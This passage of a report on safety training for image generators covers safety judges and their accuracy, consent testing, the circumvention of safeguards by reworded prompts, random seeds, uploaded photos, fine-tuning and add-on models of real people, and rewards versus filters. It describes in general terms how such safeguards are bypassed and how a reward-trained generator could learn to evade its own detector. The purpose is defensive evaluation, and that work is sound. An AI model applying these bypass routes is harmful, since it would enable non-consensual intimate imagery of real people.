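It is unclear whether this material affected PickScore's scores. But the finding shows that preference data can contain the content a safety reward is meant to prevent, along with votes in its favour. Developers have to screen preference data before they train a judge on it, even if they have already filtered the generator's training images.

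### How accurate safety judges are

Early tests showed that preference models were poor judges of safety. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on pairs of pictures, one safe and the other sexual, violent or disturbing. Excluding ties, PickScore favoured the safe picture in 42.2% of pairs, HPSv2.1 in 41.3% and ImageReward in 38.7%, so all three favoured the unsafe picture more often.

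OpenAI's GPT-4o was right every time it picked one picture over the other, but it called so many pairs ties that it got only 35.3% of all pairs right. The order of the pictures also mattered. The open model Qwen-VL-Chat got 6.8% of the safety pairs right in one order and 60.1% in the other.

Chen and colleagues also tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on feedback from six judges and had people rank the results. Feedback from Google's Gemini Ultra produced the safest generator, although Gemini Ultra had judged only 13.1% of all safety pairs correctly. A benchmark score is therefore a weak guide to how a judge will perform in training. The models are long out of date, but testing judges both on a benchmark and in training is still a good design.

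#### Results by type of harm

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan et al., 2026) compares newer judges on UnsafeBench, a collection of real and generated pictures. The table shows each judge's F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are right with the share of harmful pictures it catches, with 100 being perfect. ShieldGemma 2 is a dedicated safety classifier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general vision-language model, and SafeGuard-VL is the paper's own judge.

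| Judge | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 62.4 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 78.5 | – | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 72.9 | 57.5 | 15.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.5 | 69.1 | 55.3 | 24.5 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 89.0 | 70.5 | 55.2 | 50.6 |

NudeNet's score is low partly because it detects only exposed body parts. Even the best judge performs much worse on hate and self-harm than on sexual content. *SafeVision* (2025) reports that some narrow detectors have zero accuracy on types of harm they were not trained on.

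General tests also show large differences between classifiers. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe. Stable Diffusion's filter matched their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, a classifier called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5%, and Moderation API on 89.2%.

Speed limits which judges are practical for training. SafeVision's judge takes about 0.3 seconds per picture, while large models such as GPT-4o take about 5 seconds. Scoring 100,000 training pictures one after another would take about 9 hours with SafeVision's judge and almost six days with a large model.

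#### Judges that see the harm and still pass it

Current judges have trouble with small differences between pictures. *SafetyPairs* (2025) tested vision-language models on pairs of nearly identical pictures, one safe and one unsafe, and no model exceeded 76% accuracy. The most common mistake was calling both pictures safe.

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studied why this happens, using 60 pairs of pictures, each with accompanying text. It asked three models what a picture showed and whether the picture and text together were safe.

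| Model | Unsafe pictures missed | Missed although the model saw the hazard | Safe pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 24 of 60 | 19 | 8 of 60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39 of 60 | 30 | 8 of 60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 15 of 60 | 12 | 22 of 60 |

In most of the misses, the model recognised the hazard but still classed the picture as safe. Gemma missed the fewest unsafe pictures but flagged the most safe ones. *Omni-UBench* (2026) also warns that a filter can reach a high safety score by blocking indiscriminately.

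If a model judges poorly, a developer can ask it only for facts and use a fixed rule to reach the verdict. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label its data. Three vision-language models answered questions such as whether genitals were exposed or the setting was medical, and a program applied the rule to the majority answers. The three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers. For a reward, the facts could be "a face matches the upload", "exposure increased" and "the pose is sexual". This method doesn't help when the model gets the facts wrong, but it makes errors easier to trace.

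#### Differences between groups of people

A single false-alarm rate can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless pictures of female swimmers and 2% of harmless pictures of male swimmers. If half of the pictures show women, the overall rate is 5%. For the prompt "a photo of a swimmer", pictures of men then earn a higher average reward, so training teaches the generator to draw fewer women, which would also reduce false alarms.

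Test sets should therefore include ordinary descriptions of many kinds of people. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had women and non-binary social media users rate 1,200 pictures from two generators. The prompts described people's appearance and were not designed to get round safeguards, yet 22% of the pictures contained explicit content. One generator's developers had trained it on safe-for-work pictures. Participants rated pictures of non-binary people as younger and more sexualised. Prompts with traits often seen as unattractive, such as a wide nose, also produced more sexualised pictures.

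### Testing judgements about consent

None of these safety benchmarks tests whether a judge handles consent correctly. MJ-Bench's safety part covers toxic and sexual content, and UnsafeBench sorts pictures into nine types of harm, none of which is about consent. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a vision-language model to check ten categories, including harassment and political misinformation but not consent.

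PolicyShiftBench, a test set by Song, Xu and colleagues, comes closest. It shows a judge the same picture under different rules. For example, a nude may be acceptable for medical teaching but not for a family website. The table gives the share of correct verdicts and a paired score, which counts a pair only if the judge is right under both the rule that allows the picture and the one that blocks it.

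| Judge | Correct verdicts | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0% | Not reported |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6 |

These results date from July 2026, and newer models may do better. Many of the judges did better on nudity and violence than on privacy, which often depends on small details. The researchers trained their own judge on the same kind of rules, which partly explains its lead.

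A consent benchmark could replace the changing rule with a changing consent record. The photograph, the requested nude edit and the user would stay the same:

| Consent record | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Allows nude pictures by this user | No penalty |
| No record | Penalty |
| Allows swimwear only | Penalty |
| Expired last month | Penalty |
| Allows nude pictures by someone else | Penalty |

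A judge that penalises everything would get four of the five cases right, for an accuracy of 80%. Its paired score would be zero, because it would fail every comparison with the first case. An ordinary program can check dates and names more reliably than a vision-language model. The judge is needed to decide whether the picture goes beyond the permitted use, for instance when the clothing in a "swimwear" picture is see-through.

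### Checks before and during training

#### A separate judge for testing

ShieldDiff used NudeNet both to compute the reward and to measure the result. Such a test can't distinguish a generator that has stopped making nudes from one that has learned to make nudes NudeNet misses. Suppose a generator makes 100 explicit pictures and NudeNet detects 80 of them. If training changes all 100 into pictures NudeNet misses, it will detect none, even though all 100 are still explicit. There is no evidence that this happened with ShieldDiff, but its main figures can't rule it out.

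The test judge should have different training data and, ideally, a different design. A judge can score misleadingly well even on new data if that data comes from a source it was trained on. Piao and colleagues report that QwenGuard-7B scored 84.6 on the benchmark that accompanies its training data but 43.6 on UnsafeBench.

Human votes can have the same weakness. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models* trained one of its preference rewards on about 5 million votes from the Arena website and then tested its generators on Arena's leaderboard. The new votes show that people preferred the results, but if voters favour attractive faces, the reward and the test share that bias. In simulations by Mannering and colleagues, generated pictures with more attractive faces scored about 124 points higher than real photographs with less attractive faces on Elo, a rating system from chess.

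#### Human labels

People should label a sample of pictures without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs enough harmful pictures to measure how often the judge misses them. If the judge catches all n harmful pictures, the developer can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 harmful pictures with no misses, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

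If only 1% of pictures are harmful, finding 150 harmful ones by random sampling would mean labelling about 15,000. Sampling from prompts that often produce harm is more efficient, with a separate random sample of harmless pictures to measure false alarms. Human labellers were right 89% of the time on PolicyShiftBench, so at least two people should label each difficult picture and resolve their disagreements.

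#### The highest-scoring pictures

During training, a reviewer will find more exploits by checking pictures the judge passed than by checking a random sample. If a judge wrongly passes 2% of 16,000 harmful pictures, 320 get through. A reviewer who checks 100 of the 16,000 at random will find about two of these mistakes, but if the reviewer checks 100 of the pictures that passed, all 100 will be mistakes.

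People should therefore regularly review the highest-scoring pictures for harmful prompts, starting early in training. If several show the same exploit, such as a particular camera angle or a thin blur over exposed skin, the developer can stop training, add examples of it to the judge's training data and resume from an earlier version of the generator. Reviewing the lowest-scoring pictures for harmless prompts reveals false alarms.

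#### Several judges

Requiring two judges to agree that a picture is safe can sharply reduce misses. If each judge misses 2% of harmful pictures and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.04%. The chance that at least one of 16 harmful pictures passes then falls from 28% to about 0.6%. But if half of each judge's misses are shared with the other, the chance falls only to about 15%. False alarms also increase, because either judge can reject a safe picture. If each wrongly rejects 5% of safe pictures and their errors are independent, together they reject almost 10%.

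Two judges may have much in common. HPS and PickScore, for instance, are both built on CLIP. Developers should measure how often two judges miss the same pictures before relying on them together.

#### An option to abstain

A judge can also decline to score a picture when it is unsure. In GRPO, the safest response is to leave that picture out of the group. Giving it a score of 0.5 would be a mistake because, if the other 15 pictures are harmful and get zero, the uncertain one gets an advantage of 3.9, the same as if it had passed.

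Abstaining helps only if the judge's confidence reflects how often it is right. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in judges of text and found an average of 9 percentage points for WildGuard, a dedicated safety model, and about 20 points for general-purpose language models. Image judges may differ, so developers need to measure their own. They also need to track how often the judge abstains, because a rising rate can mean that the generator is producing more images that the judge cannot assess reliably.

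## Testing for circumvention and deciding what to leave to filters

Ordinary test prompts show how often a generator makes harmful pictures when nobody is trying to bypass its safeguards. People who want such pictures will reword a refused request, upload a photograph, keep trying or, if the weights are public, train the model further. Developers have to test each route separately because a safeguard that blocks one may not block the others. The results also help them decide which tasks to handle through the reward signal and which to leave to a filter.

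### Reworded requests and repeated attempts

A reworded request may hide the forbidden part in a harmless setting, use indirect language or ask for the picture piece by piece. A fixed list of such prompts is easy to run, but wording that defeats one model may fail on another. An automatic attack that searches for each model's weaknesses is a harder and more informative test.

Han and colleagues ran such an attack on ShieldDiff, their reward-trained version of Stable Diffusion v1.4. The attack program started from highly explicit prompts and learned to reword them. NudeNet flagged nudity in 3.3% of ShieldDiff's pictures, all of which the researchers judged to be false alarms after inspecting them. The rate was 6.8% for Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the generator away from unsafe content as it makes each picture, and 18.7% for SafeGen, which trains the generator to blur nudity. Han and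 colleagues argue that rewording is less effective against a safeguard based on pictures than against one based on text. This can't be the whole explanation, because SafeGen doesn't depend on the wording either and had the highest rate.

Hosted products have failed similar tests. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Mindgard got graphic pictures from Grok with a simple prompt that never explicitly asked for them, and that the method also worked on ChatGPT.

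A generator can fail even without a cleverly worded prompt, because each picture also depends on random starting noise, which is set by a number called the seed. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model may pass a benchmark with one fixed seed and still be unsafe with others. If a prompt leads to nudity with 5% of seeds, a test with one seed will find the problem 5% of the time, a test with 20 seeds 64% of the time, and a test with 60 seeds about 95% of the time. Training with GRPO may help if the pictures in each group start from different noise.

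Failure rates per picture also understate how likely a persistent user is to succeed. If 1 in 1,000 attempts succeeds and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one forbidden picture. A hosted service can count refused requests and suspend the account long before the user makes that many attempts. When a model's weights are public, people can run it on their own computers, where nobody counts attempts, so the same failure rate is a much bigger problem.

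### Uploaded pictures

Image editing needs its own tests because the uploaded photograph already supplies the victim's face. Han and colleagues consider undressing a clothed person the more common and practical attack on editing models, but they show only one example. In it, the original Stable Diffusion and SafeGen turned the photograph into a nude, while ShieldDiff and two rival methods did not. ForceForget's test of the same attack also started from a single picture. Han and colleagues say that using fewer denoising steps may change the results significantly, so a good result at one setting may not hold at another.

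A better test set would contain photographs of many adults who have agreed to this use, with varied clothing, poses and framing, as well as pictures of invented people. The developer would try several edit strengths and record whether exposure or sexualisation rose and whether the person stayed recognisable. Each harmful request also needs a harmless counterpart, such as a request to change the background of the same photograph. Otherwise, a model that has stopped editing pictures of people would get a perfect score.

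### Cinder's tests of FLUX.2

Cinder ran human-labelled tests for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material on five open-weight FLUX.2 models, using about 3,800 prompts, some with uploaded pictures. In February 2026, Black Forest Labs reported that its safety training had cut violations by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the models. The finished models had less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

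These differences are large, but the company published no absolute rates. Its chart shows each model's rate relative to that of the worst model tested, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. If an early version of a model had failed on 300 of 1,000 prompts, a 77% reduction would leave 69 failures and a 98% reduction would leave 6. If it had failed on only 30, the same reductions would leave about 7 and 1. A developer that has to show its safeguards are adequate, as the EU now requires, would also need the absolute rates.

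The comparison with other companies' models may also favour FLUX.2. Cinder tested early, intermediate and final versions, and Black Forest Labs used the results to improve its training. Its competitors had no such opportunity. If the final prompts resembled the earlier ones, part of FLUX.2's lead may come from preparation for this test.

Black Forest Labs says it used "targeted fine-tuning" to suppress certain concepts, but does not say whether this involved rewards. The results are therefore evidence that safeguards inside a model can work against reworded prompts and uploaded pictures, but they can't show how well a reward would work.

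The small FLUX.2 [klein] models had the fewest violations, which is encouraging because they are the ones people are most likely to run on their own computers. Cinder tested them after distillation, the step in which they learned to imitate a larger or slower model. Other developers should also test after distillation, because it may remove safeguards.

The evaluation did not measure resistance to later modification, such as fine-tuning or add-on models. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power an abuser needs, but gives no measurements.

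### Further training can undo a safeguard

Many people fine-tune open generators for harmless reasons, such as teaching them a drawing style or how to depict a pet dog. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that such training can weaken or partly reverse concept erasure, even though the person doing it has no interest in the erased concept. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives the example of a generator that had unlearned Van Gogh's style but recovered it after fine-tuning on unrelated data. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) had already described fine-tuned image generators relearning the behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

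Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Generators contain many attention heads, small components that control how parts of the prompt and the picture influence one another. Some heads barely change during ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned generators after concept erasure, the outputs of these stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than the outputs of other heads did. An erasure that relies on changing the stable heads may therefore be easy to reverse.

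Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, first fine-tunes the original generator on several unrelated subjects and ranks the heads by how stable they are. It then leaves the most stable heads unchanged during erasure, so that erasure has to change other parts instead. They report that erased concepts were harder to recover under several kinds of fine-tuning. However, SHACE is designed for fine-tuning unrelated to the erased concept, and it is harder to defend against someone who deliberately trains the generator on nude pictures.

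This research mainly concerns concept erasure, but reward training changes the same kind of weights. SafeDiffusion-R1, for example, changed only about 0.3% of its generator's weights, and there is little reason to expect such a change to be harder to undo than erasure. A developer could try freezing the stable heads during reward training as well.

To measure durability, let v₀ be the share of test prompts that produce harmful pictures with the original model, v₁ the share with the released model and v₂ the share after someone has trained it further. The part of the safety gain that survives is

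R = (v₀ − v₂) / (v₀ − v₁).

Suppose safety training lowers the share from 40% to 2%, and a harmless fine-tuning run raises it to 12%. Then R is 28/38, or about 74%. If deliberate retraining raises it to 36%, R is only about 11%. The developer should report R for harmless fine-tuning, an add-on model of a consenting volunteer, and deliberate retraining, along with how much training each took. A safeguard that breaks after 15 minutes of training protects much less than one that takes a week to break, even if both end at the same R.

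### Add-on models of real people

Deliberate modification is already common. Users load add-on models, which are small files of extra weights usually made with LoRA, alongside a generator to add a style or a person. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the sharing platform Civitai. Users downloaded them about 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Creators tagged 80% of the models as LoRA.

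Hawkins and colleagues also examined more than 15,000 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, Black Forest Labs' older models, on Civitai and Hugging Face, another sharing platform. Of the 2,083 variants that depicted real people, 96% targeted women. None of the descriptions they examined mentioned the person's consent. Many creators said they needed as few as 20 photographs, and online guides describe training that takes about 15 minutes on a consumer computer. Private people are therefore at risk too. One person depicted by a model on Civitai had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

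Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images for ethical reasons, so they do not know how many of the models can produce sexual material or how often people used them to make it. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "nude", but 14.5% were tagged "sexy", and creators had reason to hide a purpose the platform prohibited. The study also missed models that people keep to themselves or share privately.

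An add-on of this kind bypasses much of what a likeness penalty teaches. Han and colleagues tried rewards that push a generator away from a celebrity's face, and their sample pictures show it moving away. But an add-on trained on new photographs of the same person could restore the face, and the generator may never have learned a private person's face at all. The developer cannot include such a person in training without knowing that someone will target them.

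Platforms can remove add-ons, but people may upload them elsewhere. In 2025, Civitai banned content based on the likeness of real people. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face. The counts in *Deepfakes on Demand* predate the ban and no longer describe what Civitai hosts. The re-uploads are a small fraction of that earlier total, so the ban may still have made these models harder to find.

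### Services built for abuse

Many abusers use a nudifier app or website instead of running a generator themselves, so the operator chooses the model and decides what it may produce. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by the Tech Transparency Project that found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could edit pictures of women to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. Not all of the downloads represent abuse, since someone may install an app for its other functions, but they suggest how easily people can get the technology.

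Little is known about which models these services run on. Ding and colleagues found no study of the question, although Mantzarlis later traced at least two sites to a model labelled Qwen. If an operator uses an open model as released, training that makes the model refuse to undress people could disrupt the service. But an operator who earns money from undressing people has a strong incentive to pick a model without such training, keep using an old one or remove the safeguard with further training. In those cases, neither the developer's reward signal nor a filter that the operator can leave out will prevent the misuse.

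Other companies have more influence over nudifier and deepfake sites. Ding and colleagues map 11 kinds of technology behind non-consensual intimate imagery, from training data and models to app stores, search engines, hosting and payment. An earlier audit of 85 nudifier sites, which they cite, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 and that 53 offered Google's sign-on. One large deepfake site with more than 650,000 users closed in 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Such measures can also affect services whose models have no safeguards.

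### Rewards and filters compared

For developers who want to prevent abuse, a reward and a filter have nearly opposite strengths. The table compares a reward used to train the generator with a filter that checks each finished picture.

| | Safety reward | Post-hoc filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove it | Anyone who has the weights and can train them | On a hosted service, only the company; on a private computer, anyone |
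| How fast the developer can update it | After new training and tests; downloaded copies don't change | On a hosted service, often the same day |
| Can it use a consent record? | Only if the generator receives the result of the check as an input | Yes, if it runs on a server that has the record |
| What happens when someone withdraws consent | Nothing, unless the generator has that input | The next check takes it into account |
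| Cost of a false alarm | Training can spoil similar harmless pictures for everyone | One user loses one picture |
| Cost of a miss | Training can make that kind of harmful picture more common | One harmful picture gets through |
| What remains when the weights are public | The trained behaviour, until someone trains it away | Nothing, unless the user keeps the filter |

#### The filter baseline in ShieldDiff

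Han and colleagues compared ShieldDiff with the filter that came with Stable Diffusion. The table shows each method's nudity removal rate on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Stable Diffusion's filter | ShieldDiff |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual prompts | 82.06% | 97.8% |
| DiffusionDB | 57.93% | 97.6% |
| List of highly explicit prompts | 93.07% | 97.73% |

ShieldDiff did better on all three, and its results varied much less. The filter did best on the most explicit prompts and poorly on the user-written ones from DiffusionDB. Han and colleagues point out that the filter compares pictures with only 17 predefined concepts, so it may miss nudity that doesn't look like typical pornography.

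The comparison probably overstates how well the reward works, because ShieldDiff trained against the same detector it used to measure the results. The filter may also have improved on an unprotected generator by only about four percentage points on I2P, if ForceForget's figure for a closely related model roughly holds for the original.

This baseline is a good reason not to rely on that filter, but it gives little evidence about current ones, since at least one newer moderation service agrees with human labels far more often. A fair comparison today would use the same detector in the reward and the filter, allow attackers the same number of attempts against each, and measure the results with a different detector and human labellers.

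#### The case for filters

A filter can respond to events that happen after training. If a false rumour about a polling station spreads in the morning, a hosted service can add the subject to its checks by the afternoon. Retraining a generator would take longer, and each new version would need a full set of tests. A filter can also use information specific to one request, such as the user's account, the uploaded photograph and the terms of a consent record. For NCII, whether the picture is abuse may depend on that information.

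A filter's mistakes are also easier to correct. If it blocks a breastfeeding picture, the user can appeal and the company can adjust the threshold. But a generator that has learned from its reward signal to avoid breastfeeding may show a bottle instead, and neither the user nor the company may realise why.

#### The case for rewards

The main argument for using a reward is that the safeguard is part of the model wherever it is used. This matters for hosted services too. In January 2026, X limited image generation through its Grok chatbot to paying subscribers. Ding and colleagues note that free users could still make the images through Grok's website, its app and other parts of X, because several products gave access to the same model. A change in the model's weights applies to all of these products, including any that the company forgets to filter.

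A reward that reduces harmful output can also let a company use a more lenient filter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly blocking 5% of the harmless ones. It lets 5 harmful pictures through and blocks 495 harmless ones. If a reward first cuts the number of harmful pictures to 10, the company can switch to a filter that catches only 80% of harmful pictures but wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless ones. That filter lets 2 harmful pictures through and blocks about 100 harmless ones.

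Leaving some harmful pictures to a filter works only if the filter can still detect the kinds that remain after training. If the filter uses the same detector as the reward did, the only harmful pictures left may be ones that detector misses. The company should therefore give the filter a different detector and measure the filter's accuracy again on pictures from the trained generator.

### A division of labour for hosted services

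A hosted service can use both, because it controls the model and everything around it. The reward would teach the generator a general default, which is not to make sexual pictures of identifiable people and not to make realistic fake evidence of public events. The service would make exceptions outside the generator. For a request to change a photograph of a person, this could work as follows:

1. The service checks the prompt and looks for a consent record that covers the uploaded face, the user and the requested use.
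2. If there is no such record, the request goes to the generator with the safe default.
3. If there is one, a second version of the generator makes the permitted picture. The company keeps this version's weights on its own servers.
4. A filter compares the finished picture with the uploaded one and with the terms of the record, and blocks it if it goes too far.

The filter in step 4 is needed even for people who have agreed, because a request for a swimwear picture can produce a nude.

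Most services don't need to offer intimate pictures of real people, so they can leave out step 3. Doing so removes the risk that an abuser reaches the second generator with a false record, but it also turns away people who want such pictures of themselves. That tradeoff seems reasonable for a general chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

The service should also limit repeated attempts. If the filter keeps catching the same kind of picture, the developer should check by hand that the filter was right, then add the prompts that produced those pictures to the next round of reward training. An increase in blocked pictures after a new release is a warning that the reward has stopped working for some requests, even if few harmful pictures have reached users.

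### A division of labour for public weights

Developers who release model weights publicly have to do almost all their safety work beforehand, because they can't recall downloaded copies. Black Forest Labs filters nude and pornographic material out of its training data, trains its models to suppress certain concepts and supplies filters for others to use. The licences for its most capable open models require users to run filters. This gives the company grounds to act against a business that ignores the requirement, but it will do little to stop an anonymous person at home. The smallest FLUX.2 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters.

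The developer should supply a filter and switch it on by default, which helps honest companies that build on the model. Its risk estimate should still assume that abusers will run the model without the filter. Consent records won't stop them either, because users can set the generator's consent input themselves. People who want permitted intimate pictures of themselves would have to use a hosted service that can check consent.

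Public weights also change which rule the reward should enforce. On a hosted service, the combined rule is better than a ban on all nudity because it allows fictional nudes. If the weights are public, however, someone can use a generator trained with the combined rule to draw a convincing nude of nobody in particular, then use an add-on model to supply a real person's face. If the generator cannot draw nudes at all, the abuser must also find a way to produce the nudity. A ban on all nudity is therefore easier to defend for an open model, though it blocks fictional nudes and some medical and artistic uses for everyone.

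The reward offers only limited protection, because people already publish add-ons that restore sexual content. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that models openly labelled as sexual made up 3.4% of the Flux variants on Hugging Face but 12.6% of monthly downloads. An abuser can load one of these together with an add-on that reproduces a particular person's likeness. The reward still stops people who won't make that effort, and it may stop simple apps that run the model unmodified. Durability tests show roughly how much effort circumvention takes.

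If those tests show that a few minutes of training undo the safeguard, the developer has to decide whether to publish the weights. Developers often ask how much risk the new model adds to what people can already download. Black Forest Labs had Cinder test competing models partly to make this comparison. The comparison is useful but sets a low bar, because once one capable model without safeguards is available, almost any new release will seem to add little risk. A better generator can still make abuse easier and more convincing. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years.
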